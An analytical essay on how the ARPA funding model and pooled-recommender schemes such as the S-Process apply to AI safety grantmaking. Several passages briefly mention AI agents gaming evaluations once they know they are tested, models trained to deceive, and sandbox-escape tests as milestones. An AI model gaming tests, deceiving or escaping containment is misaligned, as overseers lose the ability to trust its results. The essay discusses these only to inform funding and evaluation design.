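Some government agencies already leave the choice of projects largely to one person. The US Department of Defense set up the first, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now called DARPA), in 1958. Other parts of the US government have copied it over the past two decades, including the Department of Energy with ARPA-E. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two main elements of the ARPA model: flexible administration, and programme directors with real authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them.

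ARPA recruits directors for a few years, often from universities or companies. Because they will leave, they have less of a career inside the agency to protect and can make choices that might look bad later. Their successors bring different ideas, but when directors leave, they take with them much of what they learned about past projects.

The director then looks for a technical goal that would matter if someone reached it. The goal might be a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's batteries at half the cost. Applicants know what would count as success and choose the chemistry themselves.

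Next, the director assembles a portfolio. Outside reviewers may score the proposals, but the director can depart from their ranking. For example, the director can fund three rival chemistries, or accept a proposal with mediocre scores because it tries a route no other team is taking. Ranking proposals by mean panel score doesn't allow this, because each proposal is scored without regard to what else the agency is funding.

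Each award comes with milestones, results the team agrees to deliver by certain dates. The battery team might promise a working cell after 12 months and one that survives 500 charges after 24. If the first cell fails, the director can revise the milestone, move money to another part of the project, allow more time, or end the project.

The power to stop is worth a good deal, but only to a director who can tell early which projects are failing. Suppose a programme has $30 million and each project costs $1 million a year for three years. If every project runs to the end, the money pays for ten. If the director ends six of every ten after the first year, the average cost falls to $1.8 million (1 + 0.4 × 2), and the same money starts nearly 17. Let m be the share of would-be successes that the director ends by mistake. Stopping projects then yields more successes in total if

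16.7 × (1 − m) > 10,

which means that m must be below 0.4. A director who chose the six at random would lose 60% of the successes and do worse than one who never stopped anything. The sum also assumes that seven more projects of the same quality are available.

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits only research that meets three conditions. First, the research needs a practical mission, so the model fits poorly with science pursued for its own sake. Second, the technology should be near the start of its S-curve, the typical path on which performance improves slowly, then fast, and then levels off. At the start, a modest sum can show whether an approach works, while a mature technology mostly needs small improvements that companies will pay for themselves. Third, the innovation system must be inefficient, meaning that promising ideas go undeveloped, for instance because no company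 expects to profit from the early work.

### What ARPA-E's records show

Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal records in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. ARPA-E has outside reviewers score proposals, but selection rests mainly on the programme director's judgement. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the portfolio that directors chose with the one that reviewers' scores alone would have produced.

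Directors favoured proposals that reviewers called creative and proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. On a scale where 5 is best, a proposal with five 4s has a higher mean score than one with three 5s and two 2s. A director may still prefer the second, because three reviewers thought it outstanding and the other two may have objected to what makes it new.

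The directors' preference did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. This is encouraging for any funder that lets individuals decide, because it addresses the common worry that directors will indulge odd tastes and get visibly worse research. However, the data only couldn't distinguish the reduction from zero, and with a limited number of projects, a moderate reduction could go undetected. Short-term measures also can't show whether the preference helped or hurt the main goal of funding uncertain energy research, which is to produce technology that may reach the market many years later.

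Nobody assigned proposals to directors and panels at random. The directors knew things about the proposals that the scores left out, so the finding supports letting informed people choose divisive proposals, but not a rule of funding whatever divides reviewers. Much of the disagreement between reviewers is noise, so such a rule would often fund a proposal because one reviewer was unusually harsh.

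The records also don't show how the rejected proposals would have turned out under ARPA-E's money and supervision. The directors who selected projects then managed them as well. In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney followed ARPA-E projects after the award and described how staff changed milestones, budgets and timetables, and ended some projects early. They treat these powers as part of how the agency handles risk, since it can take on more uncertain projects if it can redirect or end them later.

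That study describes what staff did, but it can't establish how much the changes helped. Staff chose which projects to intervene in, and a troubled project that got extra time differs from a healthy one in other ways too. The study still matters for interpreting the finding on selection. Divisive proposals may have done as well as safe ones partly because someone monitored them closely and ended the worst early. A funder that copies the freedom to choose projects without the later management can't count on the same result.

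### The features in AI safety funding

The table compares four AI safety funding arrangements with the ARPA model. The first two belong to Coefficient Giving. The other two are a British and an American public programme that fund technical work on related problems.

| Feature | Coefficient's AI teams | Project Tailwind | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Strong: the investigator and one other person | Probably as for the AI teams | Strong: a director sets the direction | Weak: a council selects |
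| Active grantmaking | Yes | Yes | Partly: calls for teams to fill set roles | Little: universities respond to calls |
| Stated technical goal | None that covers all the teams | A list of wanted initiatives | Yes, since revised | 15 research challenges |
| Milestones | No public account | Funding stages, without public tests between them | A candidate for a first demonstration | A demonstration at the end |
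| Stopping projects | By refusing a renewal | By refusing the next stage | Yes: it cancelled a whole technical area | Awards end after 12 months |
| Limited terms for staff | No sign of them; several leaders are long-serving | No sign of them | A new director leads the present phase | Yes, for DARPA's own managers |

Coefficient Giving's teams most resemble ARPA in how they find projects to fund. They practice active grantmaking, which means finding or creating projects and recruiting founders instead of waiting for applications. Their grantmakers also press existing grantees to think bigger, including by budgeting for more computing power and higher salaries. Two grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they have aims of their own. Epoch AI's latest grant, $68 million, is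 more than double what it received over the previous four years.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving turned this practice into a public programme with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety organizations. The programme includes talent scouts, direct outreach, pitch days, workshops and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Manifund lists three funding stages: pre-seed ($200,000 to $2 million), seed ($2 million to $20 million) and scale ($20 million to over $200 million). The call has no deadline, but Coefficient may close it if too many people respond. Coefficient also automatically filters out submissions that look AI-generated.

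The stages would give Coefficient points at which to stop funding an organization. A founder who has spent $2 million has to come back for more, and the funder can look at results before it risks ten times as much. But Coefficient hasn't published tests for the stages, so a founder can't tell in advance what a seed-funded organization must achieve to reach the third one. Investors in young companies also fund in stages, but they can look at customers and revenue.

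Tailwind's goals also differ in kind from ARPA's. The programme's examples are institutions from other industries: certification authorities and accident investigators in aviation, drug-trial regulators in medicine, and auditors and deposit insurance in finance. A funder can check whether a new auditor exists, has staff and has finished an audit, but it is much harder to tell whether the auditor has made AI safer. A two-year milestone could easily reward setting up an auditor and finishing audits without measuring the effect on safety.

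Other large funders in the field also seek out most of the projects they fund, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, leaves most proposals unanswered. These funders are more closed to outsiders than most ARPA programmes, which publish a call for proposals once the director has settled on a goal. An outsider with a good idea can answer a call, but has little chance of reaching a grantmaker who has never heard of them.

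### Safeguarded AI and the power to stop

The fullest example of the ARPA model in AI safety is the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Individual directors run its programmes, and each sets out a thesis about what their programme should make possible. The original thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme came out in early 2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim was to show that the most advanced AI could have real economic impact in settings where safety and business depend on it. The programme relied on mathematical models and proofs, which would let people check an AI system's work without trusting the system.

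ARIA divided the work into technical areas, including Technical Area 1 for mathematical tools and Technical Area 2 for machine learning. It planned to put a single founding team in charge of Technical Area 2's second phase. The call was circulating in June 2025 with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). Before the end of that year, ARIA decided to move its effort away from Technical Area 2 and expand Technical Area 1. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists Technical Area 2 as cancelled in "a strategic pivot".

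Few AI safety funders have changed course as openly as ARIA did when it dropped its £18 million plan within months. A committee that had spent a year agreeing on the plan would probably have found that harder. But the decision also had drawbacks. Teams that hoped to lead the area may have wasted time preparing, and researchers who have seen one call disappear may hesitate before answering the next. Outsiders can't judge whether ARIA was right to stop, because nobody will see what the cancelled team would have built.

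By late November, ARIA (2025) had a leading candidate for the first demonstration of its tools, a formally verified firewall, meaning one whose software is mathematically proven to meet its specification. Power grids and water systems used to rely on dedicated wires but now send much of their traffic over the internet, where attackers can reach it. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had earlier led a DARPA programme on verified software. Nora Ammann has since replaced the first programme director, who goes by davidad, and ARIA expects early work in the new phase to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics.

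A verified firewall is the kind of goal the ARPA model needs, because the proof either checks or it doesn't, and engineers can measure how much the firewall slows the connection. It is also much narrower than the original problem of getting dependable work out of a very capable AI system. A proof covers only what the specification covers, and "blocks any connection that isn't on this list" is far easier to specify than "does no serious harm". So the programme gained a testable goal, but one linked less directly to the control of advanced AI.

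### A DARPA programme without a deciding director

AI Forge, which DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched in June 2026, lacks the ARPA model's most distinctive feature, a programme manager who chooses which projects to fund. Universities answer a call with a short abstract. Riverside Research, the administrator, passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which chooses the teams for a "Pitch Day" and then the winners, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager for AI Forge, may well influence the council's decisions.

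Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. DARPA originally told universities in a request for information that it expected to spend between $750,000 and $3 million or more on each project, but the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including overhead. The US Department of War gives the programme's size as $40 million in a release that ran in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. That would pay for about 26 projects at the first cycle's cap, before administrative costs. In late August 2026 the programme had 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

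A university may submit only one abstract per cycle, with a signed letter of endorsement from its administration. If it submits several, only the first valid one is reviewed. This reduces the workload but gives part of the selection to university administrators, who may prefer an established laboratory to a strange idea from a junior researcher. The ARPA-E evidence concerns directors who could choose among divisive proposals, and under this rule some of those proposals may never reach the funder.

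DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 challenges in interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against attack. The programme's goals come from a workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Each interpretability challenge has a "driving question" but no numerical target. One such question is how to find the root cause when an AI system fails only after a long series of interactions and nobody can inspect its internals. According to its launch announcement, DARPA will revisit the challenges every six months, so the list could change twice during a single project.

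That schedule is sensible in a field where methods become outdated quickly. It also makes AI Forge more like a fast research competition on a changing set of questions than a programme to build a particular thing. The fixed 12-month term partly serves as a stopping rule, because every team must win new money to continue. But it ends promising and hopeless projects at the same point, whereas an ARPA director would try to tell them apart.

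### Discretion after the grant

Coefficient's grantmakers choose more freely than AI Forge's council members, and they can shape an organization before anyone has applied. That isn't enough to show that AI safety philanthropy follows the ARPA model or can claim the ARPA-E results as support, because those results come from a system in which directors kept working on projects after choosing them. The public record of AI safety philanthropy contains much less about how grantmakers work with projects after selection than about how they select them. Coefficient's account of its faster process describes shorter investigations, fewer approvals and bigger grants, but not what happens when a grantee falls behind.

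Coefficient may manage its grants closely in private, and its staffing would allow it. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused teams and 189 grants from its main AI fund in 2025, or between four and five new grants a year for each person. If a typical grant ran for two or three years, each person would have about a dozen open at a time. That would be manageable if all 43 did little else, but they also investigate new grants, recruit founders and plan strategy, so time spent on struggling grantees leaves less for new ones.

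The usual case for stopping projects also changes when money is plentiful. In the $30 million example, the gain came entirely from using the savings to start seven more projects. Coefficient believes the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, so extra money alone wouldn't start many of those seven. Cancelling a project would also free its people. A good engineer who leaves a failing research group after one year instead of three can spend two years on something better, and in AI safety those two years may be worth more than the money.

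Stopping a grant is also harder when the funder created the grantee. A university laboratory that loses a DARPA contract still has students, salaries and other grants, but an organization that a grantmaker proposed, staffed and paid for may close if the money stops. The grantmaker who recruited the founder would have to end the founder's job and admit to colleagues that the original idea was a mistake. Limited terms help because a new director has no stake in a predecessor's choices. Several of Coefficient's leaders, by contrast, have worked on these risks for many years, and rotating them out would lose valuable experience and deepen the shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient could keep them and have someone other than the original investigator decide on large renewals.

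### Whether the field has goals to set

Milestones require agreement about what counts as progress, which much of AI safety lacks. One reason, according to DARPA's report, is that current standard tests of AI agents don't credibly predict real-world performance, and capable agents can game a test once they learn they are being tested. AI Forge therefore asks researchers to invent better tests. A director who wanted to pay interpretability teams for hitting a target would need those tests at the start of the programme, but the programme itself would have to produce them.

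Suppose a director ignored this and required a team to detect 95% of the cases in which a model gives a deceptive answer. The team would need a collection of known deceptive answers, probably from models that researchers had trained to deceive. It might reach 95% by learning the quirks of that training and still miss a model that had come to deceive on its own. The director would extend the project, and the field could quote the 95% figure but would have little reason to trust it.

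Defenders of the ARPA model can fairly reply that its milestones were never meant to be fixed. ARPA-E's staff changed them as projects went on, and a good director who noticed the flaw would rewrite the target. But this relies on the director's judgement again. If milestones change whenever a director loses faith in them, they still help to organize conversations with the team but are much less useful as a check on the director.

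Some parts of the field, such as containment, can support precise goals. AI Forge asks for secure sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do) that don't make the agent much less useful. A director could require that an expert team fail to get an agent out in 500 hours of trying, and that the sandbox slow the agent's work by less than 10%. The result would apply only to that year's attackers and agents, so the programme would have to repeat the test with stronger ones, but the director and the grantee would know what they had agreed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done something comparable for an institutional goal. Manifund reports that the fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at risks such as leaks from their laboratories.

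The three conditions that Azoulay and colleagues set support the same conclusion. AI safety has a mission. DARPA argues that the field's challenges go underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff, which would meet the condition about an inefficient innovation system, although AI companies do pay for some safety research. The condition about being early on an S-curve is harder to meet. Even an early S-curve needs a measure of progress, such as energy per kilogram, and people in the field don't yet have one for "how well we understand this model's aims". Sandboxing, software verification and security have something close to such a measure, but work on the basic theory of alignment or on persuading governments mostly doesn't.

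For these less measurable kinds of work, a funder could still borrow the ARPA practice of choosing proposals that divide reviewers, but it would first need reviews. A grantmaker who recruits a founder through private conversations usually has no independent scores and can't know whether outside experts would be split or simply unimpressed. Three specialists could each write an assessment without seeing the others', and the grantmaker could still overrule all of them. This would take time, so it makes most sense for the largest grants, where the sum at stake justifies a few days of reading.

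### Separating the plan from the person

An ordinary grant applicant has to work out what the field needs, design a project to meet that need, and carry it out. Someone who is good at identifying needs may be a poor manager, and a capable manager may not know which project to propose. Active grantmakers can supply the ideas themselves, but they have little time and can recruit only people they know or can find. Some people in the field therefore propose that specialists in "field strategy" identify gaps and write project plans, so that a funder would only have to judge whether a candidate could run a given plan.

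Two organizations already work along these lines. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, runs the Launch Sequence, an open call for projects to prepare the world for advanced AI. People can submit ideas for projects they don't intend to lead. If IFP selects a proposal, its staff work with the proposer to develop a concrete plan, publish it, introduce it to donors and help find someone to lead the project. IFP pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each published idea. Atlas Computing, led by Evan Miyazono, prefers to employ full-time strategists to define problems that fall outside the work of existing organizations and find the right people to take them on.

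ARPA programme directors choose the goal and leave the method to the research teams, so the teams carry out their own plans. The Launch Sequence, however, can give a leader both the goal and the plan. This widens the pool of possible leaders, since they no longer need an original idea, but they must spend years on somebody else's idea. Founders often understand a plan's weak points because they have spent months questioning it, and a written document conveys only part of that understanding.

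The plan will also change. ARPA-E's staff revised projects repeatedly after the award, and a new institution is likely to need at least as much revision as an energy research project. If the leader is free to change anything, the funder is mostly betting on the leader, and the published plan matters less than the proposal implies. But requiring the leader to stick to the plan would remove the flexibility that makes uncertain work worth trying.

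Another problem is that IFP contributors earn the $10,000 when the proposal is published, whatever happens to the project, which rewards ideas that look good on paper. An ARPA director who sets a foolish goal remains responsible for it for the rest of the programme and learns from watching teams fail to reach it, but freelance strategists may never hear why their project failed. Atlas's full-time staff could more easily follow up, though they would still depend on donors who have no agreed way to tell a good strategist from a persuasive one. Funders could partly remedy this by holding back some of the fee until the project has run for a year, then paying it in return for a frank written account of what the plan got wrong.

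Having strategists plan projects for founders to lead helps most if the field is short of good plans. Tailwind's organizers think talented people are the scarcest resource, and Tailwind both lists the initiatives it wants and searches for founders. If the list fills quickly but most initiatives still lack a leader a year later, more strategists would add little. Capable founders turning up without a project would be better evidence for separating the two jobs.

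## Pooling the judgement of several recommenders

### From value curves to grants

A grantmaker or an ARPA director who decides alone brings one set of tastes and blind spots to every choice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the same applications to about a dozen people and lets each direct part of the money. It calls them recommenders because the donor still makes the final decision. Its allocation procedure is the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) develops the software and organizes the rounds.

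The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) asks each recommender to start by stating a marginal value function for each project they evaluate, which is a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do as the grant grows. For example, a recommender might think that a research group's first $200,000 would pay for two excellent hires, that the next $200,000 would do half as much good per dollar, and that the group couldn't use any more. A panel reviewer's score contains less information, because it rates the proposal without indicating how large the grant should be.

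An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time assigning some of one recommender's money to the project where, according to that person's curves, the next dollar is worth most. As a project receives more money, the next dollar there becomes worth less, so money starts going to other projects. The recommenders look at the results, vote on what to discuss, argue about it and revise their curves, and the algorithm runs again, until the last meeting.

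The donor evaluates the recommenders much as they evaluate projects. Tallinn might think that one recommender's first $2 million would do more good than anyone else's, but that this recommender would have few good ideas left by the fourth million. His curves determine how much money each recommender directs. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), he could also adjust the final amounts, and donors remain free to make grants that the process didn't endorse.

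Donors outside the round can use the results too, because the curves show where the next dollar should go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond those that Tallinn paid for.

### Strong support from one or mild support from all

Suppose two recommenders have $100,000 each, and three projects need $100,000 each. The table gives the value each recommender places on fully funding each project.

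| Project | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Beta | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gamma | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Under the S-Process, the first recommender's money goes to Alpha and the second's to Gamma, so Beta gets nothing. A funder that ranked projects by average rating would fund Beta first, then use the other $100,000 for either Alpha or Gamma. The S-Process is more likely than averaging to fund projects that somebody strongly believes in, even if others think them worthless, and less likely to fund projects that everyone thinks fairly good.

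Which portfolio is better depends on why the recommenders disagree. If they are all estimating the same thing and differ only through random error, the average is the best guess, and the S-Process has funded two projects worth 5 and missed one worth 6. This is a serious possibility, because ordinary reviewers' scores contain a lot of random error. But the first recommender may have worked in Alpha's field and know something the second doesn't. The two may also disagree about which risks from AI matter most, and then the average describes a view neither of them holds. This kind of disagreement is common in AI safety, which makes the S-Process more attractive there than in a field with settled standards.

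The S-Process can also fail to reach a compromise that both recommenders would prefer. Suppose that half the money does half the good. If each recommender moved $50,000 from their favourite to Beta, each would value the result at 11 (5 from the half-funded favourite and 6 from Beta), compared with 10 under the S-Process. But neither has a reason to move first, because a recommender who moved $50,000 alone would lose 5 and gain only 3.

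In 2025 the fund used a Synthetic Mean Recommender, which partly solves this problem, intentionally or not. It is a simulated participant whose curves are the average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted equally. If it controlled a third of the $200,000 in the example, each project would receive about $66,700. Both human recommenders would value that result at about 10.7, still better than 10.

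The 2025 results contain projects of both kinds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided that round's recommenders into three groups, called tracks, and 30 of the 88 recommendations it published drew all their money from a single track. At least two recommenders publicly disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, but it went ahead. By contrast, $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research group FAR AI came from the simulated average, and only $233,000 came from the Main and Fairness tracks, which had nine of the twelve recommenders. FAR AI looks like a real-life Beta, although its request for matching funds also raised its rating.

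### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The Main Track had six recommenders in both years. The Freedom Track, on avoiding concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track, on using AI to empower the disempowered, had three each. The 2025 figures come from the same announcement, and the 2026 estimates come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications. The 2026 results are as Manifund recorded them in mid-October.

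| Source of the recommendation | Estimate, 2025 | Result, 2025 | Estimate, 2026 | Result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12M | $15.0M | $10–20M | $13.5M |
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $14.0M | $2–4M | $31.2M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $1.8M | $2–4M | $8.0M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $3.6M | none | $10.4M |
| Total | $10–20M | $34.3M | $14–28M | $63.1M |

In 2026 the three Freedom recommenders directed about half the money, or $10.4 million each on average, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track recommender. Donors therefore hold much of the power in a pooled process, because they decide whose judgement to trust. The Freedom track's subject probably explains little of the difference in funding. In 2025 the Freedom recommenders directed $14 million, but only $1.1 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone. The Survival and Flourishing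 Fund says recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the labels lost much of their meaning.

The recommendations cover several causes, but most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86% and biosecurity's at 7%. For 2026 the fund added separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with Tallinn as the only donor. It expected to announce their results by the end of November.

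The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, was a second donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late 2023 round. The fund's table for that round lists four grants from the institute, worth about $1.5 million. So the 2026 main round, which Tallinn and Moskovitz paid for together, was not the fund's first with more than one donor, though Manifund calls it that.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has often given more than it estimated. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* compares totals with estimates back to 2019, and no round fell below its estimated range. The first round of 2023, for example, distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. The fund may make cautious estimates, but the S-Process also shows donors what their next million dollars would fund before they settle on a total, which may persuade them to give more. If so, comparing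 grant quality at a fixed budget would miss one of the process's benefits.

About $9.7 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the organization raises money elsewhere. FAR AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it has to raise nearly $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000 pledge. The algorithm rated such projects higher because the pledge might bring in new money. If the outside donors would have given anyway, the higher rating rewards organizations for already having donors.

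### Trouble over who could say no

In 2026 the fund's recommenders received conflicting accounts of who could block a grant. SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it facilitates, so it may decline to facilitate one that it thinks would do more harm than good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC asked nine organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Early messages to recommenders described the panel as a body that could approve or veto grants. SFC later said the panel had only ever been meant to advise. It attributed the miscommunication to its own internal confusion, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

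Manifund quotes a September update in which Ashkie wrote that the round's process caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC also declined to facilitate some grants that recommenders had supported. After announcing the results, the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

When one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded, there is good reason to want some kind of check, such as a veto. Suppose each of twelve recommenders independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. But a veto is most likely to block projects that divide people, and the S-Process was designed to give those projects a chance. A funder could reduce this problem by publishing in advance what counts as harm and who decides,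 so that recommenders don't spend weeks on projects that have no chance.

Another problem is that the advisers may compete with the applicants for the same money. SFC invited organizations as advisers that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, and three of the four that agreed to be named had received recommendations in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund shares each adviser's answers only with SFC's staff and the donors. This helps the advisers speak frankly, but it stops applicants from learning whether a rival objected.

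Pooling makes some conflicts of interest easier to handle than they are for a lone grantmaker. The 2025 round recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, was a Main Track recommender. Nearly all of that money came from the Freedom Track, where he didn't serve.

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of that year's recommenders, describes problems beyond the veto. SFC had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One early task was to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in it, all within an hour, or about 20 seconds per application. The recommender read no application in full and thought that several colleagues misunderstood the curves they were drawing. Even so, the recommender guessed that the fund achieves more than half of what a better system would with the same budget.

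SFC replied in the comments that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 applications and could divide the work. But 30 hours would still allow only 36 minutes for each of the 50, even without meetings. So part of the advantage of having twelve judges may be lost because each has so little time.

### Splitting the cost on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, uses some of the same ideas. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that helped develop the S-Process software. Each donor and each recommender (called an "evaluator" on the platform) lists projects in the order they would fund them (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Donors can also put recommenders on their lists and defer to them, as in the S-Process.

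When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total amounts they are giving away. Suppose donor A is giving away $10 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while donor B is giving away $5 million and would go up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays about $66,700 and B about $33,300. B alone wants the last $50,000 and pays all of it, which brings B's total to about $83,300.

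This rule spares donors a common standoff in which each waits for the other to pay, but it relies on them to be honest about what they want. If A leaves the project off its list, B pays the full $150,000, the project still gets the same amount, and A has $66,700 left for something else. Donors can change their plans whenever another donor does, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the result, so B could respond by threatening to drop the project too. If donors keep reacting to one another without settling, Habryka says he would arrange a compromise or remove someone from the round, though he thinks he probably won't need to.

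Donors pay a 3% fee to the platform and 2% to the recommenders who directed the money, with discounts for large donors. Without discounts, the fees on $45 million of grants would be $1.35 million for the platform and at most $900,000 for the recommenders. Recommenders who explain their reasoning well are likely to attract more money and so earn more, but the arrangement also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like.

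Habryka has removed several of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's requirements. Recommenders don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and there are no separate tracks. Nobody can veto another donor's grant, although Lightcone may refuse to handle the payment, and the donor then has to send the money directly. The lack of a veto protects unusual projects better than SFC's approach does, but it protects less well against harmful ones.

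Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. According to Manifund, the platform expected about $45 million by 1 November and had confirmed fifteen recommenders. The first round appeared to be decided, but Lightcone had published neither a total nor a list of grantees. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had announced a grant of $275,000. A second round was due to close in mid-December. Until the platform publishes its grants, outsiders cannot tell whether they differ from those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has the same two main donors.

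### What discussion does to opinions

Recommenders in the S-Process discuss projects before funding decisions are final, and the platform encourages its recommenders to debate in writing. People are usually more confident that discussion improves a group's decisions than studies of grant panels justify.

In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals* (2012), Fogelholm and colleagues tested whether discussion improves a panel's judgement. They randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, and both panels judged the same 65 medical proposals. If discussion brings a panel closer to the truth, the two panels should agree more after talking than before. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The kappa was 0.23 both for the scores the panels gave after discussion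 and for the averages of the reviewers' original scores.

In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier and colleagues (2017) had four panels modelled on the NIH's judge the same pool of applications. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with one another, but the four panels agreed less with each other. The opinion each panel settled on therefore depended partly on who its members were. A donor who watched only one panel would see growing agreement and might mistake it for growing accuracy.

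Discussion among reviewers doesn't change most funding decisions. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion in teleconference and face-to-face scientific peer-review panels* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2015) compared scores from before and after panel meetings. The average change was small, but it moved at least 10% of applications above or below a possible funding line. Scores got worse more often than they got better, which fits Lane and colleagues' finding that evaluators respond more strongly to negative information from one another than to positive information.

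These panels had to produce one score per proposal, which gives members a reason to settle their differences. Recommenders in the S-Process don't have to agree, so the pull towards a shared opinion is probably weaker. But a shared opinion would do more harm there, because the procedure protects divisive projects only while recommenders disagree. In the example with Alpha, Beta and Gamma, suppose discussion led both recommenders to adopt the average values of 5, 6 and 5. Both would then fund Beta first, and the S-Process would give the same result as averaging.

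One exchange from 2026 shows how hard it is to tell a useful correction from a loss of independence. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, an experienced recommender drew curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed some of them after the critic objected. The critic thought the original curves plainly misstated the recommender's views. If so, the discussion fixed a mistake. A recommender who thought the passage might be about them agreed with the criticism in general but said the original numbers made more sense in context.

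Recommenders can also influence one another without talking. The critic reports that many 2026 recommenders worked from AI-written summaries. If a summary left out a project's main weakness, everyone who relied on it would miss it, and their agreement would make the project look safer than it was. On Lightcone Commons, staff give each application star ratings before the recommenders read it. By default, recommenders can also see one another's funding orders. A recommender short of time may well copy a respected colleague, and a donor who defers to both would then count one opinion twice.

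The cost-sharing rule tends to have the opposite effect. A recommender who sees that others will fully fund a project can leave it off their own list and spend the money on something the others have overlooked. This could make the final grants more varied, but it would also make the lists a poor record of what each recommender believes.

A fund could get most of the benefit of discussion and lose less independence by having recommenders submit their first curves before they see anyone else's. They could then exchange facts, such as how many months of funding an applicant has left or whether another funder has already committed money, and revise their curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an initial and a final version of each recommender's inputs, and it lets recommenders share both. It could run its algorithm on the initial versions to see which grants depended on discussion. Following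 up those grants over several rounds would give some idea of whether the changes were improvements.

### Several large funders or one

Recommenders within one round share applications, software and donors. Separate institutions should be able to disagree more freely, which is one reason some people in the field want several large AI safety funders instead of a single dominant one. They also worry about grantees depending on one funder. If an organization gets most of its budget from one institution, a single grantmaker can force it to close by changing their mind, and its leaders may start planning around what that grantmaker will think.

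A second funder helps with this only if it is large enough to replace the first. Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all 114 organizations in its 2026 main round. A fund of that size could keep a small group going if Coefficient withdrew, but it couldn't replace Coefficient as Epoch's main funder.

Spreading money across several institutions would also limit the damage if one of them failed. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund did too, and organizations that had counted on its money had to look elsewhere. Separate funders could specialize, since vetting a $100,000 grant to a new group has little in common with planning a $100 million one.

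The usual reply is that new funders would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers. Hiring them from Coefficient would give the field another office but no new judgement. If the new funders hired beginners instead, their grants would probably be worse for some years. New funders would also duplicate overheads and sometimes pay for the same thing twice. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that recommenders have a related problem, because they give too little thought to what Good Ventures would fund anyway. A $500,000 grant to a group whose budget Good Ventures was going to fill mainly saves Good Ventures $500,000.

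Another objection is that a harmful project needs only one willing funder, so every new funder adds another chance of a mistake. Funders can reduce this risk by telling one another why they turned a project down. But if one funder misjudges a good project, sharing that funder's reasons may turn the others against it too. It would make sense for funders to share evidence of possible harm freely but keep quiet about projects they merely found unpromising.

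A second funder adds more when its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose two funders each miss half of all good projects. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 25%. Now suppose that both miss the same 40% of good projects, and that each independently misses one in six of the rest. Each still misses half, but together they miss about 42%. The second funder then catches only an additional 8% or so of all good projects, instead of 25%.

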